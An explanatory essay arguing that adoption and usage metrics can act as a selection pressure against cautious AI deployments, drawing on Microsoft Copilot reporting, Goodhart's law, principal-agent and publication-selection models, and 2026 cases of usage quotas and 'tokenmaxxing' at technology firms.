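# Adoption metrics as a selection pressure against cautious AI deployments

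## What adoption metrics count and what makes a deployment cautious

Companies, public bodies and AI developers often decide which AI systems to fund, renew or release by looking at how much people use them. Adoption metrics count this use, for example in active users, queries or return visits. Impact metrics quantify the claimed results of that use, such as hours or money saved and cases closed. Both may work against a cautious deployment, meaning an AI system in use that gives up some output to lower the chance of harm. Such a system may decline requests, hand cases to a person, or do less than it could, and any of these can look like a shortfall in a usage report. If many decision-makers drop the systems with the shortfall, those still in use will be less cautious on average, whether or not anyone wanted that. Selection is this kind of change, caused by repeatedly choosing systems according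 to some measure.

### Two assistants and one contract

Suppose a human-resources department uses two AI assistants to answer staff questions and can afford to renew only one. Each handles 10,000 conversations a month. The first settles 9,000 and passes 1,000 to a human adviser. The second passes on 3,000, because it does not interpret employment contracts and refers anything about dismissal to a person. The manager choosing between them has little information beyond a usage report.

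The department is invented, but reports like this one are common. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agents*, a guide to reporting on assistants that customers build with its software, explains a headline figure called "agent assisted hours". Where the assistant cited no document, a resolved session counts as 1, and a session that was handed off or abandoned by the user counts as 0.7. The total is multiplied by six minutes, the default estimate of time saved, to give the hours saved, which are then valued at $72 each. By that formula, the first assistant saved 970 hours in the month, worth $69,840, and the second saved 910 hours, worth $65,520.

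The seemingly modest gap of $4,320 widens if the assistants cite documents, because each citation adds another six minutes. With two citations in every settled conversation and none in the hand-offs, the first assistant leads by 260 hours, or $18,720. The difference in resolution rate is starker, at 90% against 70%.

These numbers don't measure how many of the 2,000 extra conversations the first assistant got right. An employee who gets a wrong answer and leaves without saying so may even raise the score. In Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference*, a glossary for customers, "resolved" includes sessions that the software inferred were successful without the user's confirmation. One bad answer about dismissal that led to a $5,000 settlement would erase the smaller of the two leads, and the money would come out of the legal budget. The usage report also doesn't show whether the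 second assistant's hand-offs were needed. If most were pointless, the manager would be right to drop it.

### What the counts leave out

Adoption metrics range from weak to fairly strong evidence of use. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, its workplace assistant, has unusually exact definitions for most of them.

| Adoption metric | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People with a licence or account | Whether they have ever opened the tool |
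| Logins or sessions | Visits; one conversation can produce several sessions in the count that Microsoft uses | Whether the visitor did anything useful |
| Active users | People with at least one action in a period, which Microsoft sets at 28 days | The difference between one prompt a month and a hundred |
| Queries or tokens | Requests, or the word fragments that a model processes | Whether anyone needed the output, or could rely on it |
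| Return visits | People active both in this period and in the one before | Why they came back |
| Sustained use in real tasks | Regular use for actual work; the nearest measure from Microsoft is four or more active days in four weeks | Whether the work improved |

The weakest measures produce the most impressive numbers. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure of more than a million US government employees with access to ChatGPT, but access is compatible with almost any level of use. Volume can also mislead. *A 50-year-old economics law explains why AI tokenmaxxing was always going to* (Lopopolo, 2026) cites a working paper on more than 100,000 software developers, which found that coding agents increased lines of code by 741% and actual releases by 20%. Even the strongest measure in the table doesn't fully match its name, since Microsoft's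 version counts days of use, not tasks.

Impact metrics come closer to what a buyer wants. Workers' estimates of hours saved leave out the time a colleague later spends correcting the output. A count of cases closed doesn't show whether the decisions were right. Money saved is often just hours saved multiplied by a wage, and the budget doesn't shrink unless the department spends less on staff or suppliers. In a sample report that Microsoft showed to customers, an HR assistant had saved an estimated 4,400 hours and resolved 73% of its sessions, while HR support tickets had fallen by 20%. Tickets can fall because staff get good answers or because they give up asking.

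Some impact metrics are adoption metrics expressed in other units. As Microsoft documented it in early 2025, the Copilot dashboard calculated assisted hours largely by counting actions, with six minutes for each chat prompt, summary or draft. That figure came from two studies, one of 163 office workers doing a search task and one of 147 doing a writing task, which found that people finished about six minutes faster with Copilot. The dashboard counted chat prompts when users sent them, so a refusal added as much time as a good answer, and a user who reworded the request and tried again added twelve minutes in total. Later that year, Microsoft changed how it treated meeting recaps, and its notice to customers, *Copilot Dashboard*, warned that assisted hours would rise as a result, even for earlier months, although nobody had done more work in those months.

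Still, usage is a sensible thing to count, because a tool has to be used to help anyone and software can log every prompt on the day it happens at almost no cost. Benefits take longer to appear and are harder to attribute. Microsoft cautions that Copilot is unlikely to be the only cause of differences on the dashboard, because seasons and reorganisations affect the same numbers. Manheim (2023) argues in *Building less-flawed metrics* that institutions end up with poor metrics partly because loosely related data is easier to collect than the data they need, and that the outcomes they care about may arrive outside any period they can measure. Lopopolo reaches the same diagnosis for companies that ranked staff by token consumption. A token count is easier to report to a board than the value of a better decision.

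A metric has limited influence when managers only watch it. It becomes a target when someone ties money, promotion, renewal or release to it, and that change is easy to make. Microsoft's *How we measure the value of AI at work* describes assisted hours as a method still being refined, yet promises customers wider benefits from "working to increase your number".

### Refusal, review and restraint

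The most visible form of caution is declining to answer. In a refusal, the system declines because the request may be harmful or against policy, as when an HR assistant will not tell an employee what a colleague earns. In an abstention, the system declines because it cannot answer reliably, as when the assistant finds no document on parental leave for contractors. Abstentions lower what Microsoft calls the generated answer rate, the share of questions that get a generated answer instead of a fallback message or nothing.

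Human review requires a person to check or approve a system's output, or take over, before the output takes effect. For example, an invoice system might send every bill above $5,000 to a clerk. Each bill sent to the clerk lowers the system's touchless rate, which is the share of transactions it completes with no human involvement.

Conservative design narrows or slows a system for safety, through fewer functions, longer processing or a gradual rollout. For example, a department with ten offices of equal size might open its assistant to one office three months before the others. During that time, the assistant can have at most a tenth of the active users that a full launch could reach.

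Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a correct answer is worth V, a wrong one costs H, and the chance of error is p, then answering is worth (1 − p)V − pH on average. If declining is worth nothing, a system should decline only when p is greater than V/(V + H). With V set at $7.20, the value of six minutes at Microsoft's default rate, that threshold is about 1.4% if a wrong answer costs $500 to put right and about 26% if it costs $20. A system that declines at 5% is sensible in the first setting and over-cautious in the second, but the usage report shows the same loss in both.

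Over-refusal, which researchers measure with dedicated tests, means declining a request that was harmless or that the system could have answered correctly. If a system declines 100 questions that each carry a 5% chance of error, about 95 of those refusals are over-refusals, even if declining was the right policy. A high count of over-refusals is therefore a reason to review the threshold for declining, but it does not show on its own that the threshold is wrong.

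### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A usage count becomes less trustworthy once money depends on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing about monetary policy: a statistical regularity usually breaks down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions that were operating when the data were collected, and a policy that exploits the regularity can change how those institutions behave.

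The psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with how people respond to being measured. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", he wrote, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the applicants who most needed help. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's version arguably came first. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open research glossary, credits the most quoted wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations in 1997, rather than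 to Goodhart or Campbell.

A company might find that the teams who use an AI assistant most also finish their work fastest. If it then rewards use, people with little to gain from the assistant will start using it too, and the link between use and speed will weaken, an example of Goodhart's law. Some people will game the metric by running queries they do not need, which raises measured use without speeding up their work.

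Neither law implies anything about caution in particular. In the case of the two HR assistants, nobody cheats and the counts of sessions and hand-offs are accurate, yet the more cautious system still ranks second. Generalizing from this case to a broader pressure against caution requires a further argument.

### The argument in four premises

The argument needs all four of the following, and it fails in any setting where one of them is false.

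1. A system's survival depends on the metric.
2. Caution lowers the metric.
3. The harm that caution prevents is missing from the metric, or arrives too late to affect the decision.
4. The choice recurs often enough, or is final enough, to change which systems remain in use.

The best evidence that usage affects whether a deployment survives would be a contract, promotion rule or release memo in which a usage figure decides the outcome. A chart of active users in a slide deck is much weaker evidence, since managers look at many charts they never act on. Renewals that depend on price, law or politics would be evidence against this, and recent US government purchasing leans that way. In autumn 2026, cheap introductory deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were running out under OneGov, a purchasing programme of the General Services Administration (GSA). *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic,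 touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agency promised to renew "where appropriate" and to seek the best value for taxpayers, a statement that contains no usage threshold. ChatGPT and Claude got new agreements, and Google extended its Gemini deal again in November, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Individual agencies may apply thresholds that they do not publish.

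An experiment could test whether caution lowers a metric by changing only the rule for handing off cases and comparing use before and after. The touchless rate needs no such test, because every human review lowers it by definition. A refusal doesn't reduce the number of prompts counted that day, so caution lowers that count only if frustrated users come back less often. The count would not fall if people trusted an assistant more for admitting ignorance and used it more. Under the new ChatGPT and Claude deals, agencies pay by the token, so heavy use earns the vendor more and costs the buyer more. Wilkinson quotes an analyst's warning that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. A finance office paying that bill may not mind a system that declines some of the work.

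An evaluator can test whether the harm is missing by looking for errors in the same report and checking when they appear. Some harms fall on people who are not users. A job applicant whom a recruiter's assistant wrongly screens out never rates the conversation. Other harms appear late. A mistake about pension contributions may surface at retirement, many renewals later. The premise is weaker where there is a guardrail metric, a second measure, such as an error or complaint rate, that can block a decision the main metric favours. Microsoft's glossary has several candidates. First-contact resolution excludes cases where the person has to make contact again within seven days, citation accuracy comes from reviewing a sample of answers, and "audit findings avoided" is a direct attempt to count problems that did not happen. The test for these candidates is whether a bad score on one has ever stopped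 a renewal.

Repetition can turn a small disadvantage into a large one. If cautious systems have an 80% chance of surviving each annual review and less cautious ones have a 90% chance, about 33% of the cautious systems are still running after five reviews, compared with 59% of the others. A single decision can also create a large disadvantage if it is hard to undo, as with a long exclusive contract. Buyers who keep several systems at once, or who bring back one they dropped, would be evidence against this effect. The OneGov terms make both fairly easy. The Claude agreement has no minimum purchase and the ChatGPT agreement has no spending commitment, so an agency can keep a cautious assistant for the work that needs one and pay only for what it uses.

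## How selection differs from gaming and from deliberate choice

A usage metric can make the AI systems in service less cautious in three ways. Staff can inflate the number, which is gaming. Builders can remove features that lower it, which is a design response. Decision-makers can keep the system with the higher number and drop the other, which is selection. All three can leave an organisation with fewer refusals and hand-offs, but they depend on different people knowing different things, so a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

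Suppose the manager of the human-resources department with two assistants sets a target for resolved sessions. Staff who run an assistant might game the target by marking hand-offs as resolved, so that some employees never reach the adviser they needed. The supplier might instead delete the rule that sends questions about dismissal to a person. The log would still be accurate, because the assistant really would answer more questions. Or the manager might renew only the first assistant because it has a higher resolution rate. The department would then lose its more cautious assistant even though nobody had altered a record or a setting.

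Of the three, only selection can happen when everyone involved acts in good faith. Gaming requires someone who knows that the number no longer means what its readers think, and a design response requires someone who weakens a safeguard to raise the number. A builder who deletes the dismissal rule because tests showed it was useless is responding to the tests, not to the number. Manheim discusses a half-innocent version called "strategy surrogation," in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the goal. A builder who does this means no harm but is still changing the product to raise the number. Under selection, both suppliers can ignore the metric, and the manager can value caution and be right to trust them.

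In Manheim's example from college admissions, students who take easier classes get higher grades, other things being equal. A college that admits on grades may therefore fill up with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if no student chose a class with admission in mind. Resolution rates have the same flaw because they depend on both an assistant's ability and its willingness to attempt risky questions.

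Each route leaves different evidence. Gaming produces records that don't match what happened to the cases. A deliberate design change appears in the product's change history, for example as a deleted rule. Selection leaves no evidence in any single system because it changes only the mix of systems in use. One route can also lead to another, as when a supplier sees cautious rivals lose contracts and makes its own product less cautious.

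### Paying for volume when nobody measures care

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the incentive behind gaming and design responses in a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope professors will teach well but promote them for research. Kerr urged organisations to align what they reward with what they want. A later chapter, *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), argues that much of the accounting literature then reduced rewards to incentive pay and neglected the other ways companies can influence behaviour.

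How much care a volume payment displaces, and whether an employer should offer one at all, is a question for a formal model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built one, with teachers whose pay depends on test scores as a leading example. Here the worker could be a supplier's engineering team, which divides its time between volume (effort t₁) and care (effort t₂). The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only a noisy measure of volume, with variance σ², and pays a fixed sum β plus a rate α per measured unit. To a worker with risk aversion r, the contract is worth

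αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

The worker adds volume until one more unit costs α, and adds care only for as long as it costs nothing extra, because care earns nothing. Knowing this, the employer chooses the rate that maximises the joint surplus, B − C − ½rα²σ². The result is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of volume effort and care effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort gets harder, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one adds to the difficulty of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care that each extra unit of volume displaces, so the numerator is the value of the volume gained minus the value of the care lost. If there is no noise and a unit of volume is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of care, the best rate is 0.5 when a unit of care is worth 1, and zero when it is worth 2. If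 care is worth more than that, the best rate is negative, meaning that pay should fall as volume rises.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a starker case, in which a contractor renovates a house. The owner can measure speed but not attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide them between speed and detail. If the owner offers any bonus for speed, the contractor earns more by moving hours from detail to speed, so attention to detail falls to zero. The best contract is a fixed price, even if the contractor has no aversion to risk.

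This is a model of a design response because the worker sees the pay formula and deliberately shifts effort, though the extra volume is real and nobody falsifies anything.

### Selection for publication counts

The closest worked model of selection by a volume count is Smaldino and McElreath's *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), in which laboratories compete on how many papers they publish. Selection requires that methods vary, that the variation affects which labs survive or multiply, and that new labs inherit their methods from existing ones. AI deployments can meet all three conditions. Systems differ in how often they hand cases over, that difference can affect renewals, and the next buyer can copy the settings of the systems that were renewed. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Smaldino treats malicious fraud as a separate explanation that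 accounts for some bad science but isn't needed for the argument.

The simulation has 100 labs, all honest. Each has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and an effort level e between 1 and 100, which represents rigour. More effort means fewer studies, because a lab's chance of starting one in a given time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Effort also lowers the false positive rate, which is W/(1 + (1 − W)e). One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive.

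All labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. By these formulas, such a lab publishes about 0.08 papers per step, of which 36% are wrong. A lab with the same power and minimal effort publishes about 0.68 papers per step, of which 88% are wrong. The low-effort lab makes more true discoveries, 0.08 per step compared with 0.05, but it also makes seven or eight false ones for each true one.

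After every step, the simulation removes the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the most accumulated credit, occasionally with a small random change to its methods. Smaldino and McElreath ran this for a million steps, 50 times for each setting. When they held statistical power fixed and let effort vary, average effort fell and false discoveries rose, although no simulated lab ever lowers its effort by choice.

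They then added a check that resembles an audit. Labs could repeat published studies, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for the paper. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. A simpler version of the program showed why. With enough replication, careful labs could do better on average, but the program copies the labs with the highest scores, and those were still careless labs that had escaped detection.

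The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains the state of science. Smaldino and McElreath did not publish a full sensitivity analysis. They expect the result to hold if negative findings are harder to publish or if lower effort raises output. An AI deployment meets the second condition by definition wherever the metric counts completed requests. They also note that publication volume rarely decides a career alone, and that plenty of good science survives.

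### Two systems and eight budget rounds

Suppose an organisation splits its work equally between two AI systems. System A completes every request. System B completes 92% and hands the other 8% to a person. Each year the organisation divides the next budget in proportion to completed requests, so the ratio of B's size to A's is multiplied by 0.92. After n years, B's share of the work is 0.92ⁿ/(1 + 0.92ⁿ), which is 48% after one year and about 34% after eight. The share never moves by much more than two percentage points in a year, so B may shrink without anyone ever deciding to phase it out.

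Now suppose that A makes one serious error in every 20,000 requests, that each error cancels the value of 5,000 completed requests, and that B makes none. The errors subtract an average of 0.25 per request from A's value, so its true value is 0.75. B's true value is 0.92 if the cases it hands off count as worth nothing, which understates its value because a person will settle some of them. If budgets had followed true value, B would have had about 84% of the work after eight rounds.

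The outcome depends on how much of the loss from errors the budget-holder knows about when deciding. If the budget-holder counts a fraction f of that loss, A scores 1 − 0.25f, and B wins only if f is more than 0.32. At f = 0.25, A still scores about 0.94 and keeps growing. The threshold is higher if B also makes errors. With half as many errors as A, B has a true value of about 0.80, which is still higher than A's, but it wins on the metric only if f is more than 0.64.

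Complete records may not be enough for a small buyer, because serious errors are rare. A department that sends A 2,000 requests a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no serious error. If many such departments judged A on their own experience, about nine in ten would see it beat B, and the rest would see a serious error. The careless labs that escaped detection were lucky in the same way. Pooling records would help, because a hundred such departments would expect to see about ten serious errors a year between them.

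By the same arithmetic, if the harm from a serious error is less than the value of 1,600 completed requests, A is more valuable than B even after counting its errors. In that case, a budget that follows completed requests correctly shifts money to A.

### Few choices, revised products and foresight

One objection is that institutions don't make enough of these choices for selection to matter. Under three-year contracts, eight rounds would take 24 years, and neither A nor B is likely to last that long. The simulated labs had far more time, since a million steps is about 10,000 times a lab's expected lifespan. The objection holds for slow drift inside one organisation. It is weaker when an institution keeps one system and drops the other, because one round is then enough, and when many buyers choose at once. If 1,000 departments each make one choice and 600 pick the less cautious product, the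 market has shifted within a year. That requires many of them to rely on similar metrics rather than on price or legal risk.

Another objection is that suppliers revise their systems as well as replace them. A supplier can update a product many times during one contract, so a design response may make B less cautious long before any buyer drops it. Revision can also restore caution, as when A's supplier responds to a serious error by adding a hand-off for the type of request that went wrong. A count of surviving products would not show that improvement.

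Builders revise some products through a process that is itself selection. In an A/B test, a builder gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and keeps the version that scores best. If the score is the number of completed requests, a version that hands off 7% of requests will tend to beat one that hands off 8%, even if the builder was testing a new layout or a shorter greeting and never considered caution. Because these tests can run every week, they can provide enough rounds to select against caution, unless the builder also uses a guardrail metric.

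Managers may also foresee the problem. For those who do, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result in effect implies that they shouldn't pay for volume if they can't measure care. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that firms which use them often monitor quality closely. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people could exploit a metric before adopting it. Both remedies target people who respond to the metric. A department that pays a flat licence fee has removed the supplier's reward for volume, but it still sees resolution rates on its dashboard when it decides which assistant to renew.

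Science offers some evidence that foresight is not enough. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little statistical power, and many others repeated the warning. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no sign of improving, but it didn't fall either, so the reviews are better evidence that warnings failed than that selection was making methods worse.

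### Good averages and regretted adoption

Foresight also depends on information that an honest evaluation may not supply. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, analyses a tool that is excellent on some tasks and poor on others that look similar, without warning the user which is which. Gans compares it to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the safety limit is 6 metres, an engineer who uses the plain average will approve a bridge that the walker should refuse.

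In the model, the tasks that the AI answers correctly lie along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length. The AI has to interpolate between them. Its expected squared error is greatest in the middle of each gap and averages one-sixth of the gap's length. Relying on an answer is worth 1 − error/q, where q is large if mistakes do little harm, and not using the AI is worth zero. A benchmark with one question per gap gives an average error of 1/(6λ). Real tasks fall into gaps in proportion to their length, which raises the average error to (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the correctly answered tasks are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users face twice the average error measured on the benchmark.

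Let R be q divided by the benchmark error. An organisation that goes by the benchmark will adopt the tool when R is at least 1, but its workers benefit only when R is at least 1 + CV², or 2 in the random case. In that case, at R = 1.5, the benchmark implies a gain per task of a third of the value of a perfect answer, but workers lose the same amount, even though nobody has inflated the score. Gans doesn't fit the model to data, and the model assumes that evaluations under-sample the long gaps. A pilot that tested the tool on tasks as they arrived at work would remove the discrepancy.

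A usage count might not reveal the mistake afterwards. Gans considers a worker who saves effort by delegating while the organisation bears the losses from errors. The worker keeps using the tool as long as the effort saved is worth more than the average loss. At R = 1.5, a worker who saves effort worth 0.4 per task will keep delegating at a loss to the organisation of 0.33, and will be counted as an active user. The count also combines users with different stakes. Gans shows that people for whom mistakes are serious can rationally prefer a system with a worse average and fewer extreme failures, while people for whom mistakes are minor prefer the opposite.

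Human review can make a tool like this worth using. Suppose workers can check how reliable the AI is on each task and do the risky ones without it. By Gans's formulas, at R = 1.5 with random gaps, the tool is then worth about 0.26 per task before the cost of checking, instead of losing 0.33. Checking is better than unchecked use if it costs less than about 0.60 per task, but the tool is worth using only if checking costs less than about 0.26. Workers who check would rely on the AI for only about half of their tasks, so a count of tasks given to the AI would be about twice as high for unchecked use.

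## Usage quotas and leaderboards for employees

Some employers set a minimum number of AI queries for staff, or rank them by the tokens they consume. Employees then have to find some way of raising the adoption metric. They may discover more work that the tool does well, but they may also pad the count or hand over tasks they would otherwise have done with more care. The evidence of padding is strong, but there is much less evidence on whether employees hand over such tasks.

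### A quota of 200 queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company with 46 branches across China in *When Less Is More*. In March 2025 the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, in sales, research, technical support and administration. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare an account profile and a pitch before a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

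On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered all of them to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a formal warning for missing the target once and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier account of the same company, reports that warnings began only below 180 queries.

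The share of employees who had ever used the assistant then rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. Gong, Hou and colleagues report this rise without attributing it to the quota, because the quota started in every branch on the same day and there was no branch without it for comparison. Still, 31% of employees sent their first query in April alone, and it is hard to think of a reason other than the quota. Despite the threat of a fine, about four in ten employees had still never sent a query by the end of June.

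Most employees who used the assistant aimed to meet the monthly quota of 200 queries, not exceed it. Among employees with any use in a month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use also rose near the end-of-month deadline. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% or 8% for each of the last few days.

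The company had kept the text of every query, so the researchers could use a language model to separate work-related queries from personal or off-task ones. On a sample of 1,000 queries, its labels agreed well with those of human readers (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.815). The researchers counted a query as low quality if it was off-task or exactly copied one the same employee had already sent that month. Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were low quality.

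The true share of padding could be lower or higher. Some people may have sent a question again in the hope of a better answer. But a salesperson who asked about a product they already knew well would have appeared to be doing real work.

### What disappeared when the quota fell

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the quota to 100 without looking at the queries. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches acted at once and others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota at the end of December.

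This muddle gave the researchers a way to estimate the effect of the cut, with a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in branches that had switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not. If queries per person fell by 40 in the first group and by 11 in the second, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of 29. In the model, the number of queries from employee i in branch j in month t is

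Yᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β·LowerTargetⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ.

αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between employees, and λₜ absorbs anything that affected the whole company in a given month. LowerTarget is 1 once a branch has switched and 0 before. β is the effect of switching if the two groups of branches would otherwise have followed similar trends. Several checks support that assumption. The trends were similar before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. Staff in branches that had not switched kept clustering around 200, so news of the lower quota elsewhere had not changed their behaviour much.

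| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7, or 30% of the average | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales, for sales staff in eight branches | about +7% | about +1% to +15% |

The employer's measured adoption fell 30%, and low-quality queries made up about 90% of the fall. Employees padded their usage less under the new quota, but 18% of queries were still low quality, and 11% of active users stopped at exactly 100.

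The average loss of about three work-related queries a month is less reassuring than it looks. The interval includes a loss of 14, and the estimate grew to about nine when the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend. The average also combines two opposite responses. Employees who had finished at least one month close to 200 cut about 59 queries each, a third of them work-related. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer low-quality queries and 14 more work-related ones. Some of the lost work-related queries were probably padding made to look like work, but the labels cannot show how many.

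The rise in sales, estimated from just over 500 salespeople, is the most striking number in the study and the least certain. The estimate barely moved when the researchers dropped any one of the eight branches, and it was far larger than nearly all of the effects they got by shuffling the switching dates at random. Its size is harder to accept, because in the same data each additional low-quality query in a month went with about 0.025% lower sales. Sending 28 fewer of them would therefore predict a gain of 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. The month-end rush may have been disrupting sales visits at the worst time, or salespeople may have used the assistant better once the pressure eased, but Gong and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. They also did not observe what employees did with the answers, so the study contains no evidence on whether anyone checked them.

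### Tokenmaxxing at large technology companies

In 2026, similar behaviour became common enough in American technology companies to get a name, "tokenmaxxing", which means consuming AI tokens to look good in usage statistics. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude, which covered about 85,000 colleagues and listed the top 250. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, relays a report that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That would have cost about $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, although Meta probably paid much less. Engineers there told Orosz that many colleagues were running agents that used huge numbers of tokens and produced little or nothing.

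Other companies relied more on employees' fear of a low score than on competition for a high one. A Microsoft engineer admitted to asking the AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, even though this took ten times as long, and to prototyping features only to throw them away. The engineer was new and did not want to be seen using too little AI. At Salesforce, a desktop tool showed engineers their own spending next to an expected minimum, a total of $170 a month for two coding tools. Some looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

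*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks through the company's AI tool to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon had told them that their usage would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. If staff doubt such an assurance, a metric that managers only watch can distort behaviour as a target would, even though no money or promotion depends on it.

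These leaderboards could also influence which AI systems people prefer. An agent that runs unattended all night will usually consume more tokens than one that keeps stopping to ask for approval, so anyone chasing a high count has a reason to choose the unattended agent. This would be a direct pressure against human review, but nobody appears to have measured it. Shopify partly countered this incentive by renaming its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and by cutting off access when someone's daily spending spiked, which caught several runaway agents.

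Meta's leaderboard came down within days of press coverage. Amazon closed its own, Kirorank, in May after concerns about unnecessary computing costs, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) notes that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet". By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use of AI, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Meta and Microsoft, both among Anthropic's largest business clients, were also trying to reduce their staff's use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*.

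This outcome counts against the premise that a system's survival depends on its adoption metric, because heavy use led to cuts. But the caps do little to protect caution, since a budget limit cuts careful and careless queries alike, and human review also costs money.

### AI use in performance reviews and layoffs

A leaderboard offers status, while a performance review or a layoff can affect someone's income. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) cites the clearest example of this harsher pressure, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools.

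The record at Meta is more disputed. In July 2026, 26 employees sued the company over about 8,000 layoffs. They allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly from AI token-usage dashboards, along with keystroke monitoring and algorithmic performance rankings (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). They argue that this penalised people on medical or parental leave, who could not build up a score while away. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

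The complaint's allegations are unproven, and they concern leave, not caution. But if they are true, a low usage count could contribute to someone losing their job, regardless of why the count was low. An engineer who used AI sparingly because the code was sensitive would have faced the same risk as one on parental leave.

In September, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". According to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of reporting by The Information and WIRED, the new review guidelines dropped criteria such as "usage of AI" and allow for good results to come from "AI or other means". Meta called the change a clarification and denied that it had ever used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews, though some employees remembered otherwise.

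Amazon took a middle position in October. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to the company's software engineers, calls token usage and tool adoption "deeply flawed" as metrics because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that using them as targets could do harm. The memo also defends the metrics because they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and will probably keep doing so for some time. It therefore advises managers to look at the 10th percentile of AI use to find out why people there use it so little, and at the 90th to check that heavy use is producing results.

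The part of the memo most useful for caution concerns engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools. Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing" and asks them to document the reasons and take them to their manager. That gives a careful engineer a legitimate way to explain a low usage figure, though it is less clear whether doing so is safe. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) points out that the memo calls the metrics appropriate for engineers to consider when thinking about their careers, but leaves open whether formal reviews or promotions use them. Amazon also still wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

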